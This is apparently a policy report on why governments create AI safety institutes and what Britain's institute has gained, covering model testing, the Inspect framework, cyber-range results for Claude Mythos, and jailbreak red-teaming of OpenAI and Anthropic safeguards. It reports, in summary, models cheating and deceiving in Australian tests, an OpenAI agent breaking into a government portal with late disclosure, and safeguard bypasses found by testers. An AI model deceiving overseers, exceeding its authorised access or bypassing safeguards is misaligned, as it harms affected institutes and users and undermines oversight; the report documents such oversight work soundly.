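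Germany is the clearest case of a government that wanted early knowledge of security threats. Its National Security Council decided to set up the institute, and the interior ministry is one of the two founding ministries. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the issue gained wider attention when Germans debated whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Pralle and colleagues add that, until Germany has its own capacity, it depends on what foreign institutes are willing to share. The British institute had a similar reason from the start. Its then director, Oliver Ilott, said in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", as Digital Watch reports.

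Some governments hope an institute will help them attract investment. Australia opened its institute in June 2026 at a business summit in Canberra. In his speech there (*Speech to AFR AI Summit*), Charlton, the assistant technology minister, argued that the country could "either build this industry or rent it". According to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*, the government called public trust essential to building a domestic AI industry. On this view, the institute makes people more willing to accept AI by reassuring them.

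Investment can also mean jobs in a particular city. Several German regions competed for their country's institute, and Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time. Berlin won, and Invest in Berlin, a business promotion site, welcomed the institute as an addition to the city's "tech scene". This competition partly explains where Germany put its institute, but hardly explains why it wanted one.

Evidence that governments set up institutes to help domestic firms sell abroad is mostly indirect. In 2024, Akiko Murakami, who directed the Japanese institute, pointed to an agreement with the United States on interoperable standards. Such an agreement would benefit a Japanese company if it could test a product once and sell it in both countries, but this is an inference from what shared standards do. In Digital Watch's report of her remarks, Murakami spoke of balancing innovation and regulation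 and of working with other governments, and did not mention exports.

The wish to stay close to Washington is an even harder motive to document. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, the same month the United States hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. A government that wanted to join the United States at that meeting had good reason to hurry, but so did one that wanted to work with Britain or Japan.

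The renaming of the British institute in February 2025 is just as ambiguous. The announcement came within days of a Paris speech in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Kore and Dhawan think the change fits America's hardening stance. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. His explanation is credible, because the institute had tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks since its first year, but it doesn't account for the timing.

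Kenya was the only African country among the Network's ten founding members, and no Latin American country belonged. Membership alone doesn't establish whether Kenya joined to represent a region that would otherwise have been absent. Kore and Dhawan report that critics warn institutes in poorer countries could become token members if they lack money and technical staff.

The Australian papers also suggest that governments may set up institutes to have an answer for people who want regulation, a motive governments rarely advertise. Officials called the institute, an advisory body, "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI", but they also wrote that it would have no statutory powers and would not enforce anything. Critics cited by Kore and Dhawan argue that governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter rules, though the Australian papers don't prove that Australia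 did so.

### Canada, France and Australia

Canada seems to have set up its institute mainly to support research, with a diplomatic benefit as well. The institute belongs to the innovation ministry and works with the National Research Council and CIFAR, which funds academics to study AI safety. It received C$50 million, about 2% of the C$2.4 billion AI package that the government announced in April 2024. About C$2 billion of the package was for computing power. No security agency leads the institute, which suggests that early warning of threats was not the main motive.

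The Canadian institute was also meant to support a proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, according to Digital Watch. The bill lapsed when the government suspended Parliament in January 2025, two months after the institute's launch. The institute might have supplied a regulator with expertise, but it was left with research and international cooperation.

In July 2024 two French public bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE, set up a centre to develop new evaluations and run regular testing campaigns. The Centre for Future Generations classed the new centre's role purely as research. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, the government announced a national institute, INESIA. It brings both bodies together with the national cybersecurity agency and a government team that analyses digital platforms, without creating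 a new legal entity.

The date suggests that France wanted an institute to show its summit guests, and coordinating existing bodies was a cheap way to get one. INESIA answers to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which suggests that France also had lasting interests in security and industry. Mistral, a French developer, could benefit from respected French tests. Concern about AI safety is a less convincing explanation on its own, because France moved the emphasis of its summit away from safety.

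The record is fuller for Australia, and it shows that the government announced its institute before it had finished planning it. The minister's office asked for a draft press release, which officials supplied on 20 and 21 November 2025. A senior official approved the main briefing on 24 November, and the announcement followed the next day, during National AI Week and alongside an industry conference. The plan attached to the briefing still listed "develop AISI establishment plan" as a task for that week, and defining the institute's scope, objectives and performance indicators as work to be done. Officials reported that they were well advanced in planning its structure and recruitment, but the order of events suggests that the government timed the announcement for its political value.

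The industry department runs the Australian institute as a branch of its technology policy division. One of its four teams tests models, and the others track risks, advise agencies and keep in touch with regulators. A separate body, the National AI Centre, passes the institute's findings on to businesses and the public. This design suits a government that wants informed officials and a voice abroad. The institute's budget of about A$7.5 million a year is hardly enough to rival Britain's.

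All three countries put an economic ministry fully or partly in charge of their institutes and launched them close to an event where the news would be noticed. Diplomacy and industry are therefore the best-supported motives in each case. Security has a formal role in France, and may have had a larger role in Australia than the redacted papers show.

### Motives that conflict

A government that wants AI companies to invest has a reason not to embarrass them, but its testers are supposed to find faults in their products. Australia faced this conflict within weeks. In July 2026 Charlton revealed that government agencies had begun testing powerful models and warned that some were already cheating and deceiving. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young noted in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that a company whose technology had behaved this way wanted to expand massively in the country.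 Britain now has a similar conflict within a single office, which contains both the institute and the taskforce for AI growth. Neither arrangement is evidence that anyone has softened a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell if someone had.

Germany's institute needs developers to trust it, but the agencies that house it enforce the law. The Federal Network Agency coordinates national enforcement of the EU's AI Act, and the BSI has its own powers over information security. Pralle and colleagues write that a developer may decide to show the institute nothing, because if it shared an unreleased model, the Federal Network Agency could learn of a problem and ask the European Commission to act on it. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer.

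Developers can gain from an institute that has no powers. OpenAI's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), records that the company supported the creation of a German institute and offered its experience from other countries. OpenAI may want competent testers, prefer an advisory body to a regulator, or both.

A focus on security can also limit diplomatic leadership. Britain's institute excluded bias and freedom of speech from its work when it changed its name. This gave it a clearer task and probably made cooperation with Washington easier. But governments that worry most about how AI treats their own languages or minorities have less reason to follow an institute that has set those questions aside. An institute that exists to help domestic firms would instead be suspected of judging foreign competitors more harshly. Japan's institute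 may face this suspicion because many of its members, including some leaders, work there part-time while keeping jobs in industry.

Australia has since decided that an advisory institute is not enough. On 18 June 2026, sixteen days after the institute became operational, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that could fine frontier developers. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that companies would also have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, though the government is still writing the legislation. The institute works with frontier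 developers under voluntary agreements, and if it passes what it learns to the new regulator, they will have the same reason for caution as they do in Germany.

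## What has Britain gained from its institute?

Britain's institute has no more power over developers than Australia's, but it opened two and a half years earlier, with much more money and a prime minister's support. It has since tested models that no other government outside the United States had seen, and testers elsewhere rely on its software. There is much less evidence that it has changed what other governments do. In September 2026, an American developer launched a major model without letting the institute test it first.

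### How Britain built the institute

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the executives. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. The companies whose models it would test had therefore helped make the case for it, which probably made it easier for the institute to ask for access to those models.

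The AI Security Institute hired quickly. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, as well as leaders recruited from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 the technical team had passed 30 and the institute had announced an office in San Francisco. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and now chairs the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion.

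The institute began testing unreleased models within months of its launch. At the end of 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later its director at the time, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models. Anthropic says its work with the British and American testers began with consultations and grew into continuous testing at several stages of a model's development.

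The agreements behind this access are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere each promised to work with the institute as part of a wider memorandum with the British government. Google DeepMind signed a research agreement that covers shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft followed in May 2026. Because most of these promises are part of a broader relationship, a company that refuses a test may lose some goodwill with a government that also buys its products. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

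### Inspect

In spring 2024 the institute published Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU site that follows public-sector software, a test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of scenarios and target answers, "solvers" that put the model through them, and "scorers" that grade the results. Anyone can use or change the code under its open-source licence. In June 2026 the institute added a guide to the equipment that large evaluations need, such as secure places to run untrusted code, and invited other organisations to use it in "building their own AISI".

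The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect, the institute's testing framework, has more than 240 contributors and more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a London company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests how well models act on their own, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. The institute chose these testimonials, but they are convincing because both organisations could write their own software, and Apollo already had. The institute also reports that other governments' testers use Inspect, but does not name them.

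Such copying is a sign of standing more than of influence, because a government that runs Inspect still decides what to test and how to interpret the results. Britain does benefit in practice, since outsiders improve the tools its own testers use every day.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. It gave access to the companies in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed around the model. The Decoder reports that another 40 organisations received access. The New York Times found that the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

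The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete challenges at this level before April 2025.

Each of these challenges tests an isolated skill, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude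 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that technology, so the failure showed little about its skill against industrial controls.

The results could understate or overstate the threat of real attacks. Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker with a bigger budget might have got further. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

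Others dropped these qualifications. CEPA wrote that the institute had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", although the model had failed on the only range that resembled such infrastructure. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that the institute had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claims that Mythos could discover new vulnerabilities. But the published tests used practice systems, and the institute listed finding vulnerabilities in real-world systems as future work.

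*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", the range the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that models' cyber capabilities doubled every eight months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then improved faster than the new estimate.

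The institute's comparison of Mythos with GPT-5.5 may have been its most useful contribution. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited the institute's finding that the two models were comparable and noted that anyone could use OpenAI's. Most outsiders could not have checked this because they had no access to Mythos. The finding also mattered in practice, because restricting one model protects people less if an equally capable one is on sale.

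Several governments responded to Mythos, but it is hard to tell how much the British evaluation influenced them. According to The Decoder, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI had not been able to test the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the EU's AI Office had also talked to Anthropic without getting access. These governments wanted to examine the model themselves, and Germany later founded its own institute, which suggests that they did not regard a British report as a substitute for their own testing. Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany followed within three months, though neither country needed Mythos as a reason to sign.

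### What testing changed at the companies

The fullest account of British testing is *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by OpenAI, whose systems the institute tested. It describes how the institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf and was released that July, and GPT-5, released that August.

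OpenAI gave the testers much more than a normal user gets, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations, and could have individual defences switched off to test the rest. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again.

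The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers (the models that flag dangerous content). For example, the institute found settings that let harmful material in or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed them. By the end, finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many requests, took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

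OpenAI describes improvements in response to "some" reports of flaws in its safeguards and does not date each one, whereas CEPA says the company fixed all of the flaws, more than a dozen, before GPT-5's release. CEPA also says the flaws would have let users develop biological weapons, but a user who got through a gap in the safeguards would not necessarily have been able to make one. OpenAI says some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without the institute's special access.

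The tests changed OpenAI's decisions, but the company also spent more than 5,000 hours on other tests of its biological safeguards and might have found some of the flaws itself. The American centre offers a clearer example. It found a way to take over a user's ChatGPT Agent session that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its work with the two governments' testers uncovered a jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Credit is hard to divide between the two governments because NIST, the American standards agency, attributes the improvements at both companies to its centre's research, "completed in partnership with" the British institute.

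Safeguards have generally become harder to break. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. This doesn't show how much the institute contributed, since developers had their own reasons to invest in safeguards. The models are still not secure, as the same team needed only about six hours in spring 2026 to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

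### "An indispensable partner"

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI on 28 April 2026, Kendall (2026) said she wanted Britain to have "greater control and greater leverage" by becoming "an indispensable partner" in the global technology system. She rejected the idea that a country needs to build every part of its own AI industry. The government would back British AI companies and work more closely with other middle powers, including on standards for how people use AI. She proposed that these countries invest together in parts of the industry where they had an advantage, and pool their efforts on security, with the institute as Britain's main contribution.

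Kendall made one easily checked promise, that the Network, which Britain chairs, would publish best practice on evaluating models at its July meeting. The institute published an account of international best practice and open questions from that meeting, in Seoul, on 23 July.

Becoming indispensable is much harder for a country that gives its testing software away. Britain would need something that others could not copy, and the obvious candidate was early access to American models.

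On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the UK institute before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not explain its decision. The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). But on 25 September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from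 the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "unserious" to base Britain's AI strategy on its AI safety institute for more than another two years. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could come to see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The evidence since then is mixed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", so Britain had apparently recovered at least some access. But the Cabinet Office did not specify whether the tests came before release, and its wording implies that Washington had some say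 over access.

Whatever its reason for refusing, Anthropic could launch a major model without testing by Britain's institute, which is useful to developers but not essential.

### The institute in Burnham's government

Andy Burnham's government gave AI a more prominent place in Whitehall when it took office in July 2026. It described its new AI Taskforce as an empowered unit answerable to the prime minister, like the one that procured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The institute shares an office with the Taskforce, but the government's announcement did not make the institute part of it.

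Jade Leung, who helped to build the institute and was its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also gave up her full-time posts, including adviser to the prime minister, for personal reasons. The institute therefore moved closer to the prime minister, but its most senior technologist no longer advises the prime minister full-time.

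By the end of November the institute had Burnham's attention anyway. Its directors warned him of growing risks in a letter dated 29 November, which the institute published the next day (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter drew on the institute's measurements of cyber capabilities, which had improved even faster since February. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could build better AI without human control.

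The Prime Minister also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI safety, and offered other countries the institute's expertise. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but it does not specify the institute's share.

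The institute has therefore most clearly influenced Britain's own government. Burnham had other reasons for concern. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and attackers, probably using AI, had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. But he named the institute as a source of his concern and asked it to publish its advice. Newspapers abroad also covered the letter. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), in Denmark's *Jyllands-Posten*, reported on it under a headline that called its writers the people who know most about AI safety in the world.

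### Documented and claimed gains

| Gain | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Over 30 models tested by the end of 2025, then Mythos and GPT-6 Astra | Documented, but developers can end it |
| Safer products | OpenAI and Anthropic describe specific changes | Documented; the effect on real misuse is unknown |
| Copied tools | Apollo Research and METR use Inspect | Documented; government users are unnamed |
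| Invitations and partnerships | Agreements with several countries, and the Network's chair | Documented |
| Influence on British policy | Burnham's response to the letter | Documented, alongside other causes |
| A model for other institutes | Australia consulted Leung before opening its own | Plausible |
| Influence on American policy | Proposed US rules resembled British practice | Claimed, with no evidence of cause |
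| Being indispensable | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test | Not achieved |

Australia is the best evidence that the institute has influenced another country's policy. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. She is well placed to know, but she also has a reason to think the visit mattered. Australia had already endorsed the idea of such institutes in Seoul in 2024, so Leung may have influenced the design or timing more than the decision.

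The case that Britain has influenced American policy is weaker. In May 2026 the same newspaper wrote that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with "some similarities" to the British approach. But the United States has had its own testers since 2023, and any government worried about dangerous models might think of examining them before release. Showing British influence would require evidence that American officials changed their plans after seeing what Britain did.

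### Rival explanations for Britain's position

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA it succeeded because it had early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. He also said its partnership with Washington rests on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is plausible, because developers want intelligence agencies' knowledge. Anthropic has praised governments' expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers think, and Beaumont came to the institute from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

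But Canada is also in the Five Eyes and has had an institute since 2024, and Anthropic did not give that institute Mythos to test. The Canadian institute mainly funds research, so the alliance may help only countries that already have strong testers. The alliance also did not protect Britain's access in September. Membership seems to make cooperation acceptable to Washington without guaranteeing it.

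Google DeepMind's presence in London explains how the institute found staff better than how it got access to models. Because of DeepMind, Britain had people who had worked on frontier models, and the institute hired some of them early. But the best-known British results concern models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in San Francisco, so DeepMind's location does not explain the institute's access to them.

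Money matters for the quality of an institute's work. The New York Times puts the British institute's government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million this year for the US centre. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than the American one. Yet American organisations received Mythos 5.1 and the British institute did not, so nationality counted for more than money in that case.

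Starting early gave the institute time to earn developers' trust and establish Inspect before many alternatives existed. Its early start can't be the whole explanation, because the American and Japanese institutes are about as old, and neither was the obvious source for a public assessment of Mythos.

These explanations mostly depend on one another. Sunak's backing brought money, which paid for testers trained by DeepMind and others. The testers impressed the developers, and the alliance with Washington made it easier for American companies to share their models. With only one country to study, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed. The Canadian and Japanese cases suggest, though, that neither intelligence ties nor an early start would have been enough alone.

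### Could another country repeat it?

A rich country could copy much of what Britain did, and the budgets proposed for Germany's institute are similar to Britain's. The software and the guide to running it are free. Staff are harder to get, because Britain's recruits accepted far less than companies would have paid them. Some may have done so because the institute was new and had few equivalents, and people might be less willing to accept lower pay to join a tenth institute.

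Access to unreleased models would be even harder for a newcomer to get. A developer gains a lot from its first capable government tester but probably less from each later one, and every extra copy of an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. If the US government is becoming more protective of American models, a newcomer would also be asking at a worse time than Britain did in 2023.

Newcomers can start with open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission. In July 2026 the UK institute found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A country without any access agreements could therefore study capabilities close to the frontier, though only months after closed models with those capabilities were released.

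The European Union has gained some access to AI models by another route. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model in 2026, and in September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks with Anthropic. The EU has a large market and legal powers over developers, which most countries hoping to copy Britain lack. Even so, ENISA was still waiting for the newer Mythos 5.1.

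## How do Singapore, Japan and South Korea seek standing?

Britain's institute relies on early access to American models, and Anthropic withheld that access in September 2026. Singapore, Japan and South Korea seek standing mostly in other ways. Singapore offers testing methods and a place where American and Chinese scientists can meet. Japan promotes an international code of conduct for AI developers. South Korea has a safety institute, but its main ambition is to become a leading AI producer.

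| Country | Aim | Instrument | Result by late 2026 | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Earn the trust of both American and Chinese experts | AI Verify; a yearly conference on safety research | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei | Agreeing on research priorities commits nobody to act |
| Japan | Lead the making of international AI rules | The Hiroshima Process | 69 countries and the EU in its Friends Group; 35 reports from companies and others in 2026 | Nobody checks the reports, and China takes no part |
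| South Korea | Rank third in AI, behind the United States and China | Public investment, domestic models, a safety institute | Third place in one category of one ranking | A bigger AI industry need not make others want its advice |

### AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, launched AI Verify in 2022. Companies use this toolkit to test their own AI systems against eleven principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight.

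AI Verify includes software that tests AI models for fairness, robustness and explainability. For a bank's loan-scoring model, for example, the software can compare error rates across groups of applicants, check whether small changes to the data alter the result, and estimate which facts about an applicant counted most. Software cannot measure principles such as accountability, so the company assesses those with a checklist and records its evidence. The toolkit then produces a report that the company can show to customers or regulators.

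The original toolkit could not test large language models, and a separate tool for them, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024. By then IMDA had made AI Verify's code free to use and set up a foundation to develop it, whose members included Google, IBM and Microsoft. The American standards agency NIST has also worked with IMDA, which is a modest sign of Singapore's standing. The two agencies published a guide that maps AI Verify to NIST's risk framework, so that a company following one can reuse that work for the other.

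British testers use Inspect mainly to find out what a new model can do, whereas AI Verify is for companies that want to show that a product works as they claim. Singapore's institute has brought the same interest in finished products to the Network. It wrote guidance on testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to build realistic test environments and how to choose measures that reflect both a system's result and how the system reached it.

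AI Verify's weakness is that companies test their own systems. IMDA sets no pass mark, and companies can keep poor results private. This makes the toolkit easy to adopt, but outsiders learn less from its reports than they would from independent tests.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an eight-member committee wrote a draft beforehand and revised it after several rounds of comments. The committee included professors from Berkeley, MIT and Beijing's Tsinghua University.

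American and Chinese researchers took part, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers or governments.

The participants sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", such as thresholds for unacceptable risk, where a developer would gain by sharing results even with rivals. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. Leaving out policy research made agreement easier, because nobody had to take a position on export controls or on who should regulate whom.

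A second conference in May 2026 brought in large Chinese technology companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

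The new document adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also gives priority to the safety of open-weight models and to tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which include giving an agent only the permissions it needs ("least privilege") and ensuring that people can interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes the relevant rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. This comes close to what Tran means by translating between rival systems of governance.

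Singapore has been more successful at connecting scientists and companies than at connecting governments. Both years' contributor lists include staff from the British, Japanese, South Korean and EU testing bodies, but neither identifies anyone from the US centre. The 2026 list includes two researchers from an academy under China's industry ministry. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit whose staff attended the 2025 conference, also connects Western and Chinese scientists and has organised meetings between them since 2023.

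It is unclear whether the consensus has changed what anyone does. Evidence of change would be a company or government funding a project because the document recommended it, or sharing results it would otherwise have kept secret. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and say that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. Singapore can host the scientists who develop such methods, but it has little power over the incentives of American and Chinese companies.

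Singapore may have more influence as a go-between in its own region. It chairs the working group on AI governance of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In an action plan published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Singapore's IMDA offers to help lead a comparison of ASEAN's AI guide with the code of conduct that Japan promotes. If the two correspond, a company in Jakarta or Manila could follow both without doing the work twice. Singapore is well placed for this task because it belongs to ASEAN and has worked closely with the G7 on AI. The task also doesn't require the United States and China to trust each other.

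### Japan's Hiroshima Process

Japan held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, in 2023. In May the group agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process, and by the end of October its members had settled on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists actions that developers should take to follow the principles, such as looking for risks before and after release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, and protecting them against theft. According to *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, G7 ministers combined the principles, the code and plans for joint projects into a single policy framework that December.

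A voluntary code has little effect if nobody knows who follows it. Italy took up this problem when it held the G7 presidency in 2024. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) recounts that the members asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer. According to the Washington think tank Brookings, it then launched the reporting framework at the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies answer the questions, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

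The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. In May 2026 it launched a second version of the framework, which is simpler for small companies and has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. The OECD (2026) says more than 50 organisations promised to complete the new version. It published 31 of the new reports on 2 October and four more by 19 November.

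OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all reported under both versions, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme that began in Tokyo. But the total is a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part, because it includes the company that runs the Paris metro and a South Korean private school. Some organisations that had promised a report had not published one by 19 November, including the French developer Mistral and two Japanese companies that had reported in 2025, SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

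France also accounts for much of the increase in reports. The OECD's public list shows no French organisation in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the new version was presented in Paris. The number of Japanese organisations in the main round stayed at seven. A country that wants influence abroad benefits more when additional foreign organisations report than when more of its own do, although Akinai (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, regards the unchanged Japanese number as a problem for Japan.

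The main doubt is how much the reports are worth. The OECD states that it does not review or verify them and that taking part does not certify that a company follows the code. A developer could therefore describe its risk management in flattering terms without anyone checking. Still, companies answer similar questions in public, so customers and journalists can compare the answers and hold companies to them later. That may discourage some false claims, but it is a much weaker check than an inspection.

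### Support from other governments

In May 2024 Japan launched the Friends Group for countries that support the spirit of the Hiroshima Process. By August 2026 its members were 69 countries and the EU, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The United States, Singapore, South Korea, India, Kenya and Nigeria all belong, but China does not. Members exchange information, and joint projects are voluntary, so joining commits a government to very little.

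Attendance is a better test of members' interest. When the group met in Tokyo in March 2026, 34 of its 66 members took part, including Japan. The ministry's account, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, lists ministers from eight other countries, four of them in Southeast Asia (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia). No other G7 country sent a minister. Japan seems to have the most standing among governments that are still working out their AI policies and could use its help. The World Bank announced at the meeting an academy to train people in such countries.

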